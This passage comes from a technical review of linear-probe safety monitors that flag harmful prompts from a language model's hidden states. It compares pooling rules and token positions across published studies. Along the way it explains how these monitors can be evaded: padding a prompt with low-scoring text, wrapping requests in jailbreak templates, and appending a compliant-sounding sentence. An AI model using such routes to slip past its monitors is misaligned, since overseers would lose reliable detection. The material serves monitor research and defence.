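The following numbers are invented for illustration. A harmful prompt has six tokens with scores (−1, 0, 3, 4, −1, −2), and a harmless prompt with one alarming word has scores (−2, 3, −2, −2, −2, −2). The monitor flags any prompt whose pooled score is above 1.

| Rule | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Result at threshold 1 |
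|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2 | −2 | Misses the harmful prompt |
| Mean | 0.5 | −1.17 | Misses the harmful prompt |
| Maximum | 4 | 3 | Flags both |
| Softmax-weighted mean, τ = 1 | 3.63 | 2.84 | Flags both |
| Best two-token mean | 3.5 | 0.5 | Correct on both |

Only the best two-token mean separates the prompts at this threshold. The harmful prompt has adjacent scores of 3 and 4, while the alarming word in the harmless prompt has a score of −2 on each side.

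Some of the other failures come from the choice of threshold. The mean would separate the two prompts at a threshold of 0, and the maximum would at 3.5. The last-token rule can't separate them at any threshold, because its scores are equal. The other four rules would get a perfect AUROC on this pair, because AUROC depends only on the order of scores.

The softmax result also depends on the temperature. At τ = 5, the setting McKenzie and colleagues use, the scores become 1.55 and −0.24, so the softmax rule would be correct at threshold 1 as well. However, the effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of a probe's scores, because doubling all the token scores has the same effect on the weights as halving τ.

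The two-token mean does well because the example puts the harmful evidence in two neighbouring tokens and the misleading evidence in one. But a programmer's question about how to kill child processes has two alarming words in a row, "kill" and "child". If each scored 3, the highest two-token mean would be 3 and the monitor would flag the question.

### What happens when the prompt gets longer

If the attacker adds 94 tokens to the end of the harmful prompt, each with a score of −1, the total score falls from 3 to −91 and the mean falls from 0.5 to −0.91. The two high scores are still there, but they have been diluted from a third of the scores being averaged to 2%.

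The harmless prompt with the same added text has a mean of −1.01. The added text reduces the gap between the two means from 1.67 to 0.10. A lower threshold could still separate this pair, but it would also flag short harmless prompts whose tokens score slightly below zero.

The softmax-weighted mean at τ = 1 falls more slowly, from 3.63 to 2.19. It would drop below the threshold after about 274 added tokens, because the tiny weights on those tokens add up. The maximum stays at 4 and the best two-token mean at 3.5, however long the added text is. Kramár and colleagues use this property in a probe called MultiMax, which has several value vectors, takes the highest token score for each, and adds the results.

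The maximum has the opposite problem with length, because every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token of a harmless prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, a 10-token prompt would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1,000-token prompt about 63%. Scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true increase is probably smaller, but a threshold chosen on short prompts may still be much too low for long ones.

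He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to reduce false alarms from isolated technical terms, such as biological vocabulary in a legitimate question. They compute rolling means of token scores over 16 tokens and average the eight highest, aiming to require evidence from several windows. However, the windows overlap, so one extreme token raises up to 16 of them equally and could produce all eight of the highest means. Averaging within each window still reduces that token's effect to a sixteenth of its score. During training, they also penalize window scores that vary widely within a harmless conversation. They exempt harmful conversations because the evidence there can be in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

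Template tokens can dilute a mean even in a short prompt. Bajwa and Poesio found that these tokens made up 53% of a typical training example for their high-stakes probe, and left them out of the average because they were identical in both classes. This is sensible for template tokens before the user's text, but less obviously right for those after it, since refusals depended heavily on the later tokens in Leong and colleagues' experiments.

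### A probe trained at one position and read at another

If a designer trains a probe on the last token, where it gives good results, and then applies it to every token to find the harmful part of a prompt, the scores at earlier tokens may not mean the same thing as the score at the last one.

One reason is that the mean and spread of hidden states vary by position. In an invented example, one number in the hidden state has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at the final prompt token. The probe standardises it by subtracting 10 and dividing by 2, so a value of 14 becomes +2, which counts as strong evidence of harm. At ordinary words, the same number has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of 6 is just as unusual there, but the probe still subtracts 10 and divides by 2, which gives −2. Taking the highest score in the prompt would then miss the most suspicious word.

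A probe can also make the opposite error and give a confident reading where there is nothing to detect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that last-token truth probes assigned confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of" near the start of a statement, before there was enough of it to be true or false. The probes were trained only on complete statements, so they were not trained to recognize unfinished ones.

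Standardising also needs care when the probe pools first. *When Do Model Internals Help?* describes mean probes fitted to standardised averages. An average over many tokens varies less from prompt to prompt than a single token does, so if a designer applies the scale learned from those averages to single tokens, many of them will look extreme. The prompt's mean score is still correct, because of the equality above, but a maximum over the token scores may mostly reflect ordinary variation.

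The mismatch can also arise when the model changes but the position doesn't. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports tests of probes moved between base models and further-trained versions of them. At the last prompt position, the moved probes separated the classes less well in the upper layers. For judgements about a text's authorship, separation fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations. Probes trained and tested on the same version could still decode the information there, although often less well after the further training. An operator who updates a model therefore has reason to retrain its probes, even if the template and pooling rule are unchanged.

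Similar reasoning partly explains why Bajwa and Poesio leave last-token directions out of their steering experiments. Their steering changes every token position, while those directions come from only one.

### One label for many tokens

One solution is to train the probe on all the tokens it will read, but the usual training label applies to the whole prompt and doesn't identify which tokens are harmful. Copying that label to every token in a harmful request labels even "How" and "do" as harmful.

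In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic explain how this affects prompts that begin the same way. They work on monitors that read a conversation while the model is answering. Suppose the training data contain the questions about killing a person and killing a process, the first labelled harmful and the second harmless. The two are identical up to the word "a", so half of the labels on those tokens are harmful and half harmless. Standard training therefore pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm at each of them. If harmful prompts with that beginning were nine times as common as harmless ones, it would push towards 90%, before the text had asked for anything harmful.

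The solution is to weight each token's training error by exp(sₜ/τ), where sₜ is now a rolling mean of 16 scores. At τ = 1, a position with a score of −4 gets about 0.03% of the weight of a position at +4. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore score the harmless opening low with almost no increase in training loss, provided that it scores some later position high. In a harmless conversation, the highest scores get the most weight, so training concentrates on the most likely false alarms. The formula resembles softmax pooling, but it weights errors during training and does not combine scores when the monitor runs.

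A designer could also train directly on the maximum. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on Anthropic's monitors, explains that this can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token affects each update. If that token is an irrelevant word early in training, the update strengthens the probe's response to it. The paper's solution is to mix training on the maximum with ordinary training on every token, and to change the balance as training proceeds.

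Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead try to recover the missing token labels. They first train a classifier on whole statements, using the multiple-instance assumption. They then label the highest-scoring tokens of the positive statements as positive and all other tokens as negative, and train a second classifier on these labels. They also use the structure of their statements. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can be positive, because the earlier words don't settle whether the statement is true. Harmful prompts rarely have such a clear boundary, so a probe for harm would have to rely more on the first classifier's scores.

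### What it costs to read every token

Reading every token with a linear probe takes very little computation compared with running the model. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or 8,192 operations per token and about 8 million for 1,000 tokens. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 16 trillion for the same prompt, so the probe adds about one operation for every two million the model performs.

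The differences between pooling rules are equally small. A last-token probe needs 8,192 operations for the whole prompt. Attention pooling computes two products per token, one for the query and one for the value, so it needs about 16 million. Averaging the hidden states before scoring needs about 4 million, because the monitor only adds the states and scores one vector.

Cunningham and colleagues read all layers at once, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. They calculate 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, assuming 46 layers and a width of 4,096. McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which would give about 667,000. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion operations per token, at least 10,000 times either figure.

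Training takes more resources, because the designer may have to store the hidden states. At two bytes per number, one layer's states take about 8 kilobytes for one token, 8 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, and 8 gigabytes for a million. Kramár and colleagues report that including such long prompts in the training data multiplied the resources needed for training by 22.

### Updating the score as tokens arrive

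A monitor that checks a prompt before the model answers has all the prompt's tokens, so it can use any of the rules. A monitor that keeps running while the model answers needs a score it can update with each new token.

- For the mean, it stores the sum of the scores and the number of tokens.
- For the maximum, it stores the highest score so far.
- For rolling means, it stores the last m scores and the highest window mean.
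- For softmax and attention pooling, it stores the current weighted average and the total weight.

The last update is less obvious, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that the monitor doesn't have to recompute them. If A is the current average, Z is the total weight, and the new token has weight e and value v, then:

new Z = Z + e

new A = A + (e / new Z) × (v − A)

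In the worked example, the softmax-weighted mean of the first three tokens is 2.79 and their total weight is 21.45. The fourth token has a score of 4 and a weight of exp(4) = 54.60. This is 72% of the new total, so the average moves 72% of the way from 2.79 to 4, reaching 3.66. For long texts, the monitor stores the logarithm of the total weight, Z, because Z itself could become too large for the computer to represent.

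He et al., by contrast, say that mean, softmax and attention probes need the full conversation. The two accounts are compatible if the full conversation is needed for a reliable score rather than for computing one at all. The monitor can calculate the running average after ten tokens, but these probes were trained on averages over complete conversations, so a threshold that works at the end may not work halfway through.

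A monitor can't undo the decision to stop an answer. A running mean may rise above the threshold and fall below it later, after the user has already lost the rest of the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore uses the highest probability so far, which never decreases, as one of its two training targets.

Cunningham and colleagues use rolling means during training but an exponential moving average when the monitor runs. At each token, this average moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the new score, so the monitor needs to store only one number instead of the last 16. With a fraction of one half and a starting value of 0, the average in the worked example peaks at 2.69 for the harmful prompt and at exactly 1, the threshold, for the harmless one. Using different averages creates a small mismatch between training and use. The team did not test the moving average during training because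 the rolling mean already worked well.

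## Does the final prompt token beat all tokens on standard tests?

In Mohammad and Bayazıt's direct test on harmful prompts, run on three models, a detector that read the final prompt token scored two to three F1 points higher than one that averaged over all tokens. Other researchers have compared the two methods on other properties of a text, where averaging sometimes scores higher. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, look for violations of written rules. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, separate true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones. Bajwa and Poesio look for high stakes, deception and sycophancy, which in their data means agreeing with a user's false belief.

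Only Mohammad and Bayazıt read the final prompt token. The other studies read the last token of the text they score, which may be a review, a model's reply or the answer to a question. Every row of the table except the first gives AUROC. Ranges cover different models or, for high stakes, two ways of fitting the probe.

| Study and property | Text scored | Last token | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
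| Mohammad and Bayazıt, harmfulness | a prompt | F1 86.3 to 89.3 | F1 83.7 to 87.2 |
| Sadhu and colleagues, rule violations | a rule, then a case | 0.952 | 0.853 |
| Sadeghi and Becker, truth | an answer | 0.957 to 0.969 | 0.941 to 0.956 |
| Sadeghi and Becker, sentiment | a review | 0.968 to 0.983 | 0.983 to 0.991 |
| Bajwa and Poesio, high stakes | a conversation | 0.686 to 0.687 | 0.737 to 0.774 |
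| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy | a reply | up to 0.879 | lower |

### The test on harmful prompts

Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, HERALD, combines readings from every layer of the model.

1. At each layer, the researchers fit a direction that separates the last-token hidden states of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. They use linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the difference in means and gives less weight to patterns that vary widely among prompts with the same label.
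2. For a new prompt, HERALD computes the cosine similarity between the last-token hidden state and the direction at every layer. A model with 32 layers gives 32 scores.
3. It reduces these scores to seven numbers, including the score at the final layer, the total rise from the first layer to the last, and the earliest layer at which the score passes a threshold.
4. A neural network with 288 parameters turns the seven numbers into a verdict.

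The design relies on how scores change across layers. The scores of harmful prompts tend to rise steadily with depth, while those of harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate.

To compare positions, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden states with those of the first token or with the mean over all tokens. In a separate test, they replaced the fitted directions with random ones.

| Model | Random directions | First token | Mean over all tokens | Last token |
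|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2 | 80.6 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| OLMo2 7B | 79.9 | 82.4 | 87.2 | 89.3 |

The last token leads the mean by 2.1 to 2.6 points. HERALD's scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.3 between training runs, so the lead is probably not due to random variation in training. The lead is modest, though, because the mean achieves about three quarters of the last token's improvement over random directions. For comparison, omitting the preprocessing step that scales every hidden state to the same length lowers the last-token version's score by 1.2 to 1.5 points, more than half the size of its lead over the mean.

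Mohammad and Bayazıt say the last token leads because attention gathers context at the end of the prompt and averaging over tokens dilutes the signal. Their test can't confirm either explanation. They don't state whether they fitted new directions for the mean and the first token or reused those from the last token. If they reused them, part of the lead comes from using directions fitted to the last token.

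The first-token scores are also hard to explain. Llama prompts open with a fixed start token, whose hidden state is the same for every prompt. A detector reading it would have to flag every prompt or none, so on a test set with both classes its F1, averaged over the classes, could not exceed 50. "First token" therefore probably means the first token of the user's text. Even then, the score probably reflects how the prompts in these collections tend to begin, and the last token's hidden state can also contain information about those openings.

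Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the comparison as a test on WildGuardMix, which also supplied their training data, but the last-token scores match their averages over eight test sets. They also write that HERALD beats all four guard models they tested on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, whichever chat model it is used with. In their results, only the OLMo2 version does, scoring 98.4 against 96.9 for the best guard model. The other three versions score between 92.1 and 95.8. These errors don't overturn the comparison of token positions, but a two-point lead needs independent replication before a designer relies on it.

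### Where the evidence lies in the text

Dilution is easier to see in Sadhu and colleagues' data, because part of each text is nearly useless for the task. Their cases come from OmniCompliance, which covers 20 fields of regulation and policy, such as data protection and health privacy. Each text states a rule and then describes a case, and the team removed the sentence that reported the outcome. Their probe is a difference-in-means direction between compliant and violating texts, which they read at the last token in Llama 3.2 1B.

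| Reading | Mean AUROC over 20 fields |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over response tokens | 0.932 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

The "response tokens" are presumably the case description, since the team also gives the case to guard models as a response to judge against the rule. If so, leaving the rule out of the average closes about 80% of the gap by which the mean trails the last token (0.079 of 0.099).

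The rule is a poor predictor of the label in this collection. The last-token probe reached 0.955 with the rule deleted, slightly more than with the rule included, and 0.563 with only the rule. A mean over all tokens therefore mixes useful scores with nearly useless ones, and a longer rule adds more of the latter.

The last token's lead depended on the evidence coming just before it. When Sadhu and colleagues put the rule after the case, so that the text ended on the rule, AUROC at the last token fell to 0.668. That token could still attend to every word of the case, but the difference-in-means probe could no longer recover the label well from it.

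For comparison, a random direction reaches 0.714 on the original texts. This is above 0.5 because the team's procedure tries each direction at 17 depths in the model and keeps the one that works best on validation data. The mean over all tokens does no better than random directions in nine of the 20 fields.

Bajwa and Poesio found that the best way for a probe to read a prompt's tokens depends on the data, even within one model, Llama 3.1 8B. To detect high-stakes conversations, they trained probes on single user messages and tested them on real conversations with several turns. Probes that used every token did better than last-token probes (see the ranges in the first table), and a learned attention probe reached 0.755. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' view that evidence of high stakes is often spread across the conversation.

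For sycophancy, last-token probes did best. In these data, a professor states a false belief about, say, which country a city is in, and the assistant either repeats it or corrects it. The replies follow a template and often differ only in their final word, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the difference. The attention probe came close to the last-token probes on the training domains because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one example, it gave 38% of its weight to the token that repeated the professor's claim.

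For deception, the last token's performance seemed to depend on how the probe was fitted. On the two new test sets combined, logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum by minimising classification errors, reached 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token. A difference-in-means probe at the last token reached 0.696, close to the best result.

Bajwa and Poesio's method also slightly favours the mean, because they chose the layer for each behaviour by testing a mean-pooled probe and then used that layer for all the probes, including the last-token ones. This makes the last token's win on sycophancy more convincing and its loss on high stakes less so. McKenzie and colleagues, whose high-stakes data Bajwa and Poesio reused, had also found last-token probes weak, but they too had picked the layer with a mean-pooled probe, so their result doesn't remove the doubt about the high-stakes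 loss.

Plain harmful requests may resemble the sycophancy data more than they resemble the high-stakes conversations. Many are short, and the words that settle their meaning often come near the end, as "process" does in "How do I kill a process?". This would give the last token an advantage on benchmarks of short requests, but it might lose that advantage on long prompts where the harmful part comes earlier.

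### How much comes from fitting the direction at the last token?

A direction fitted at the last token can give misleading scores at other tokens, so a probe that uses it to score every token is at a disadvantage. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison shows how large that disadvantage might be. They scored each text in three ways.

- Last token: they fitted a direction to the last-token hidden states and read it there.
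- Maximum: they kept the last-token direction, scored every token with it and took the highest score.
- Mean: they averaged the hidden states of each text, fitted a new direction to the averages and scored the average.

They included only the tokens that should carry the property: the answer for truth and the whole review for sentiment. This avoids much of the dilution seen in the compliance data. They used no chat template, so the results are not direct evidence about template tokens. The last two columns show the change in AUROC from the last-token reading.

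| Property and model | Last token | Maximum, last-token direction | Mean, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truth, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truth, Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment, Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

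The maximum scored lower than the last token in all six cases, by 0.070 on average. The mean, which had its own direction, scored slightly lower than the last token on truth and slightly higher on sentiment, and its average over the six cases was within 0.001 of the last token's. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the last token's advantage over the maximum was significant in all six cases. Its advantage over the mean was significant only for truth in Llama and Gemma, and none of the mean's gains on sentiment were significant.

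The maximum and the mean differ in the pooling rule as well as in the direction, so the experiment doesn't show that nearly all of the last token's lead comes from the fitting. Sadeghi and Becker make a narrower claim, noting that hidden states at earlier tokens have their own averages and spread, and that they never fitted a direction to all token positions. Their result shows that a last-token direction works badly when applied to every token, but a direction fitted to individual tokens might do better.

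They did run a partial check, using the direction fitted to averaged hidden states to find the highest-scoring token. Using that token never worked better than using the last token. However, that direction was also fitted to a different kind of hidden state from the ones it scored, since averages vary less than individual tokens do.

The maximum also suits truth and sentiment poorly for a reason unrelated to fitting. A high score in these tests means true or positive, so one kind sentence can give a negative review a high maximum, and the complaints in the rest of the review don't lower it. But one harmful request can make an otherwise harmless prompt harmful, so the maximum may do better on harm than it did here, even with the same direction.

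The method of fitting a probe can matter more than the token position. Last-token probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 with directions that adjust for the spread within each class, but only 0.60 to 0.89 with a plain difference in means. For truth in Gemma, using the difference in means lowered AUROC from about 0.97 to 0.60, a drop several times the largest loss from pooling.

A position can therefore look bad because a simple method works poorly on its hidden states. Sadhu and colleagues used differences in means for their pooling comparison, so some of the gaps they found might shrink with another method. The choice of method mattered much less in HERALD, where using a difference in means lowered F1 by only 0.5 to 0.8 points at the last token.

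### Do last-token probes read surface patterns?

Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported in 2025 that the last token's hidden state was enough to build a strong detector of unsafe prompts. The 2025 paper on ShieldHead, a safety classifier that reads a chat model's own hidden states, also supports reading the last token. These results show that a last-token probe can work well, but not that probes at other positions would do worse.

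Standard tests also don't show what the probe has learned. Wang and colleagues argue in *False Sense of Security* that these probes may recognise surface patterns, such as typical wording and sentence structure, rather than meaning. Their last-token probes were almost perfect on familiar data but failed on harmful requests from another collection, and they flagged most harmless rewrites that kept the original structure. If this is generally true, comparing token positions may only show which position retains more of the wording.

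Sadhu and colleagues' work on compliance adds evidence for this objection. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.896 on their cases, below the last-token probe's 0.952 but above both the mean and the maximum over all tokens. A sentiment direction that the team had fitted to film reviews, with no training on regulation, scored higher than the word counts, at 0.914.

Before the experiment, the team had set a stricter test, which required the last-token probe to beat the best simple baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 fields. The probe did so in 11, with an average lead of 0.027.

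Reading at the end made the probe much more sensitive to the last thing written than the word-counting classifier, which ignores order. Adding one sentence in the tone of a compliant text to the end of a case made the probe reverse its verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while the classifier reversed only 3.4%. A sentence with the opposite verdict at the start of the text had almost no effect on the probe.

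A further experiment tested the main argument for the last position, that it can combine information from the whole text. The team wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases. For example, one rule might forbid keeping records for more than 90 days while the other requires keeping them for at least 90. A company that keeps records for 400 days breaks the first rule and follows the second, and a company that deletes them after 30 days does the reverse. Each rule and each case appears equally often in violations and non-violations, so a probe has to combine the rule and the case to identify a violation.

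The last-token probes from the earlier experiments scored 0.50 to 0.54 on these texts, close to guessing. The best probe trained on these texts reached 0.670. A chat model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one word, but it scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step.

The one-word result suggests that the model had not worked out the answer by the time it began to reply. If so, the problem lies in the model's computation as well as in the choice of token, and averaging over the prompt might not help either. The result doesn't transfer directly to harm, because comparing numbers with a rule is different from recognising a request for a bomb. But it shows that a position can have access to the whole text without its hidden state combining the parts correctly.

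Two results count against the objection. Sadhu and colleagues removed the part of the last-token score that vocabulary, sentiment, length and another surface measure could predict. The remainder reached 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions, so the hidden states contained some information beyond these features. Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test is also evidence that the last instruction token encodes more than surface features, because adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers about whether a request was harmful.

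Better training data may also reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues drew harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections, which may differ in style, while HERALD's training collection contains both kinds. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained the Llama version on a different collection, Aegis, its F1 on HarmBench fell from 97.6 to 84.9. This drop is substantial, but much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues observed. The two results use different measures and test sets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

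Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. Sadhu and colleagues' last-token probe flagged 43.7% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words, and their word-counting classifier flagged 40.6%. Both were trained on compliance cases, which did not prepare them for such questions. But their similar error rates give little reason to think that the probe captured the questions' meaning better than a word count did.

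These results don't show that averaging over all tokens would be safer. The average includes the hidden states of alarming words, many of which come before the words that make the question harmless. A single sentence added at the end affects the average less than it affects the final token, but alarming words may affect the average more. To settle this, researchers would have to test probes fitted to the final token and to the average on the same harmless rewrites and added sentences.

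### What a fair comparison needs

Each way of reading the prompt should have its own direction, layer and scaling, all fitted to the same labelled prompts. A probe that scores individual tokens also needs to be trained on individual tokens, with a method that works when each prompt has only one label. The tests so far favour either the final token or all tokens. Sadeghi and Becker reused a last-token direction for the maximum over tokens, while Bajwa and Poesio used a layer chosen for the mean over tokens.

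Searching over more settings can also raise a probe's score by chance. Sadhu and colleagues' random directions reached 0.714 after a search over layers and 0.775 after a larger search. A pooling rule with an adjustable window or temperature has more settings to try than a last-token probe, so it has more chances to fit chance patterns in the validation data. Researchers can check for this by running each probe's search on random directions and comparing the probe with that baseline.

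The comparison should also report the last instruction token and the final prompt token separately. Papers often treat them as one, but Zhao and colleagues found that they may carry different signals. The mean needs at least two rows in the results, one with the template tokens and one without. In HERALD's comparison, for example, it is unclear how much of the mean's disadvantage would remain if the average covered only the user's text.

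Prompt length can bias a comparison in either direction, because extra text tends to raise the maximum and can dilute the mean. If the harmful prompts in a test are longer than the harmless ones, as jailbreaks often are, the maximum gains an advantage unrelated to harm, and if they are shorter, it is at a disadvantage.

In the compliance data, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.566. That is a weak cue, but its 0.066 margin over chance is larger than the 0.020 gap between the last token and the mean over response tokens. Matching the lengths of harmful and harmless prompts would remove this cue. Researchers could also add the same neutral text to both classes, at the start of some prompts and the end of others. Mohammad and Bayazıt's test with added text doesn't serve this purpose because they lengthened only jailbreak prompts and didn't include the mean.

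Finally, an operator needs to know how many harmful prompts each reading catches at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate. The monitor with the higher AUROC can catch fewer of them at that rate. Suppose a test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

- Monitor A scores 90 of the harmful prompts above every harmless one and the other ten below every harmless one. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it catches 90% of the harmful prompts without a false alarm.
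- Monitor B scores every harmful prompt above 95 of the harmless ones but below the other five. Its AUROC is 0.95, yet at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches nothing.

A maximum over tokens could behave like monitor B if a few harmless prompts each contain one token with an extreme score. HERALD's results don't show whether this happens. The last-token version flagged an average of just over 1% of harmless prompts across seven general benchmarks, including school mathematics and programming, but Mohammad and Bayazıt don't report this figure for the mean over tokens.

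The threshold also has to hold on new data. Sadhu and colleagues set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms in one field of regulation and applied it in the others. The median false-alarm rate was 7%, but the rate exceeded roughly 26% in about one in 20 pairs of fields. AUROC barely reflected this, falling only from 0.952 to 0.943. A fair test would therefore set each reading's threshold on one collection of harmless prompts and measure false alarms on another. It would also need thousands of harmless prompts, because a 1% false-alarm rate in a set of 100 is a single prompt.

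## When does the final prompt token miss a harmful request?

Standard tests mostly use plain requests, which state the harmful goal directly. An attacker can place the same request inside other text, such as a role-play script. Doda tested whether probes at the final prompt token still detect these wrapped requests. On three chat models, the probes detected about 95% of the plain requests but only 64 to 87% of the same requests when wrapped.

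### The same requests, plain and wrapped

The probes follow the design of *SafeSwitch* (2025), a system in which a probe reads the model's internal state and switches on a refusal component if the prompt looks unsafe. The original probes read the state after the model has written three tokens, while Doda's read it at the final prompt token, before the answer begins. If they miss a harmful request, the refusal component stays off and the model answers as usual.

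Doda used the released probe for Llama 3.1 8B and trained equivalents for Mistral 7B and OLMo3 7B. All three probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then made 900 test prompts by wrapping requests from Sorry-Bench in jailbreak templates from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests and attacks. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

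| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Same requests, wrapped | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

The probes also caught at least 96% of the plain requests in two unfamiliar collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, so the drop comes from the wrapping around the requests.

A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but it would also flag more XSTest questions, of which the probes already flag 23 to 36%. Doda concludes that the threshold isn't the main problem. That is plausible, but the paper gives results at only one threshold, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

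Wang and colleagues found that last-token probes rely on surface patterns, which could explain both kinds of error. A wrapper changes the phrasing around the request, and XSTest's harmless questions contain alarming words.

### What the probe reads and what it ignores

Each probe first reduces the hidden state's 4,096 numbers to 64 weighted sums, then uses those to classify the request. Because 64 might be too few to preserve the evidence in a wrapped request, Doda trained probes with up to 1,024. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, hardly changed on Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

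The test may be a poor measure of the probe's capacity. Doda describes the probe as a linear readout with a bottleneck. If every step is linear, the weighted sums combine into one, whether there are 64 or 1,024. Widening the bottleneck would then affect training but not what the trained probe can distinguish.

Doda also measured how much of the difference between two groups of prompts can affect the probe's score. The score depends only on the part of the hidden state inside the subspace defined by the 64 weighted sums. Doda took the difference between the groups' average hidden states and computed the share of its squared length that lies inside this subspace. For example, if a hidden state had two numbers, the probe used only the first, and the groups' averages differed by (3, 4), the share would be 9/25, or 36%.

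| Difference between averages | Llama | Mistral | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful minus harmless training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| Missed wrapped minus harmless training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

Missed wrapped prompts differ from harmless ones at the final token, but 96 to 98% of that difference, measured by squared length, lies outside the 64-dimensional subspace the probe uses. The remaining 2 to 4% compares with about 1.6% for a random direction in the full 4,096-dimensional space. A small share inside the subspace doesn't by itself prevent detection, since the probes catch 95% of plain harmful requests, for which the share is only 9 to 13%.

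Doda takes these figures as evidence that wrappers move the final hidden state away from what the probe learned to recognise. But part of the result follows from how the groups were chosen. A missed prompt is, by definition, one that the probe scores as safe, so the average missed prompt must differ from the average harmless prompt mainly in ways that don't affect the probe's score.

The comparison of caught and missed prompts has the same weakness. Within the subspace, the difference between the two groups has a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 with the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. Caught prompts therefore resemble plain harmful ones there more than missed prompts do, which is expected because the probe was trained to detect plain harmful prompts.

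### The probe fires at the request, but also elsewhere

Doda applied the same probes at every token position to find out whether the evidence appears earlier in the prompt. In some of the prompts missed at the final token, Doda could match the tokens of the original request inside the wrapped text. In every one of these, the probe fired somewhere within the request. The scores in the table are averages.

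| Model | Missed prompts | Request located | Highest score in the request | Score at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 250 | 87 | 0.998 | 0.174 |
| Mistral 7B | 118 | 65 | 0.998 | 0.168 |
| OLMo3 7B | 328 | 127 | 0.946 | 0.121 |

On a sample of plain harmful requests, the average score also peaked near 1, but was still between 0.89 and 1.00 at the final token. Doda concludes that the failure is positional, because the unsafe evidence is available at the request but no longer exposed at the final token.

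Taking the highest score over all positions flagged 100% of the wrapped prompts on all three models, but it also flagged 100% of the harmless XSTest questions. On Llama, the average maximum was 0.998 both for XSTest questions and within the missed harmful requests.

That result undermines the evidence for a positional failure. If the probe scores high somewhere in every harmless question, a high score somewhere in a harmful request doesn't show that the probe detected harm there. The probes were trained only at the final prompt token, so their scores at other positions can be misleading.

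The comparison isn't exact, because the maximum for XSTest covers the whole prompt, while the maximum for harmful requests covers only the request. The high scores in the harmless prompts might all fall on the start token or on template tokens, in which case a high score within a request could still be informative. Settling this would require comparing the highest score within a harmful request with the highest score within a harmless request of similar length, in the same wrapper.

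The located requests may also be unrepresentative. They account for only 35 to 55% of the misses, and Doda leaves the others out of this analysis. A request that the wrapper has rewritten or encoded can't be matched token for token, and the model may recognise the harm least clearly in such requests.

### What token heatmaps can show

A heatmap that colours each word of a prompt by its probe score appears to show where the harm is. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) drew such heatmaps for Llama 3.1 8B in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, also known as *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*. They trained 55 linear probes, one for each kind of harm, such as employment scams or weapons, using ten harmful prompts of that kind and ten harmless ones per probe. The probes took the output of the attention step as input, which worked slightly better than using the residual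 stream.

The high scores often fell on relevant words. The weapon probe, for example, picked out "weapons", "attack" and "chemical".

However, the colours show only relative scores, because the team rescaled the scores within each prompt and layer so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Raw scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so would 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The highest-scoring word is therefore always fully red, even in a harmless prompt. The team also chose the example prompts partly because they contained words that the probes scored highly.

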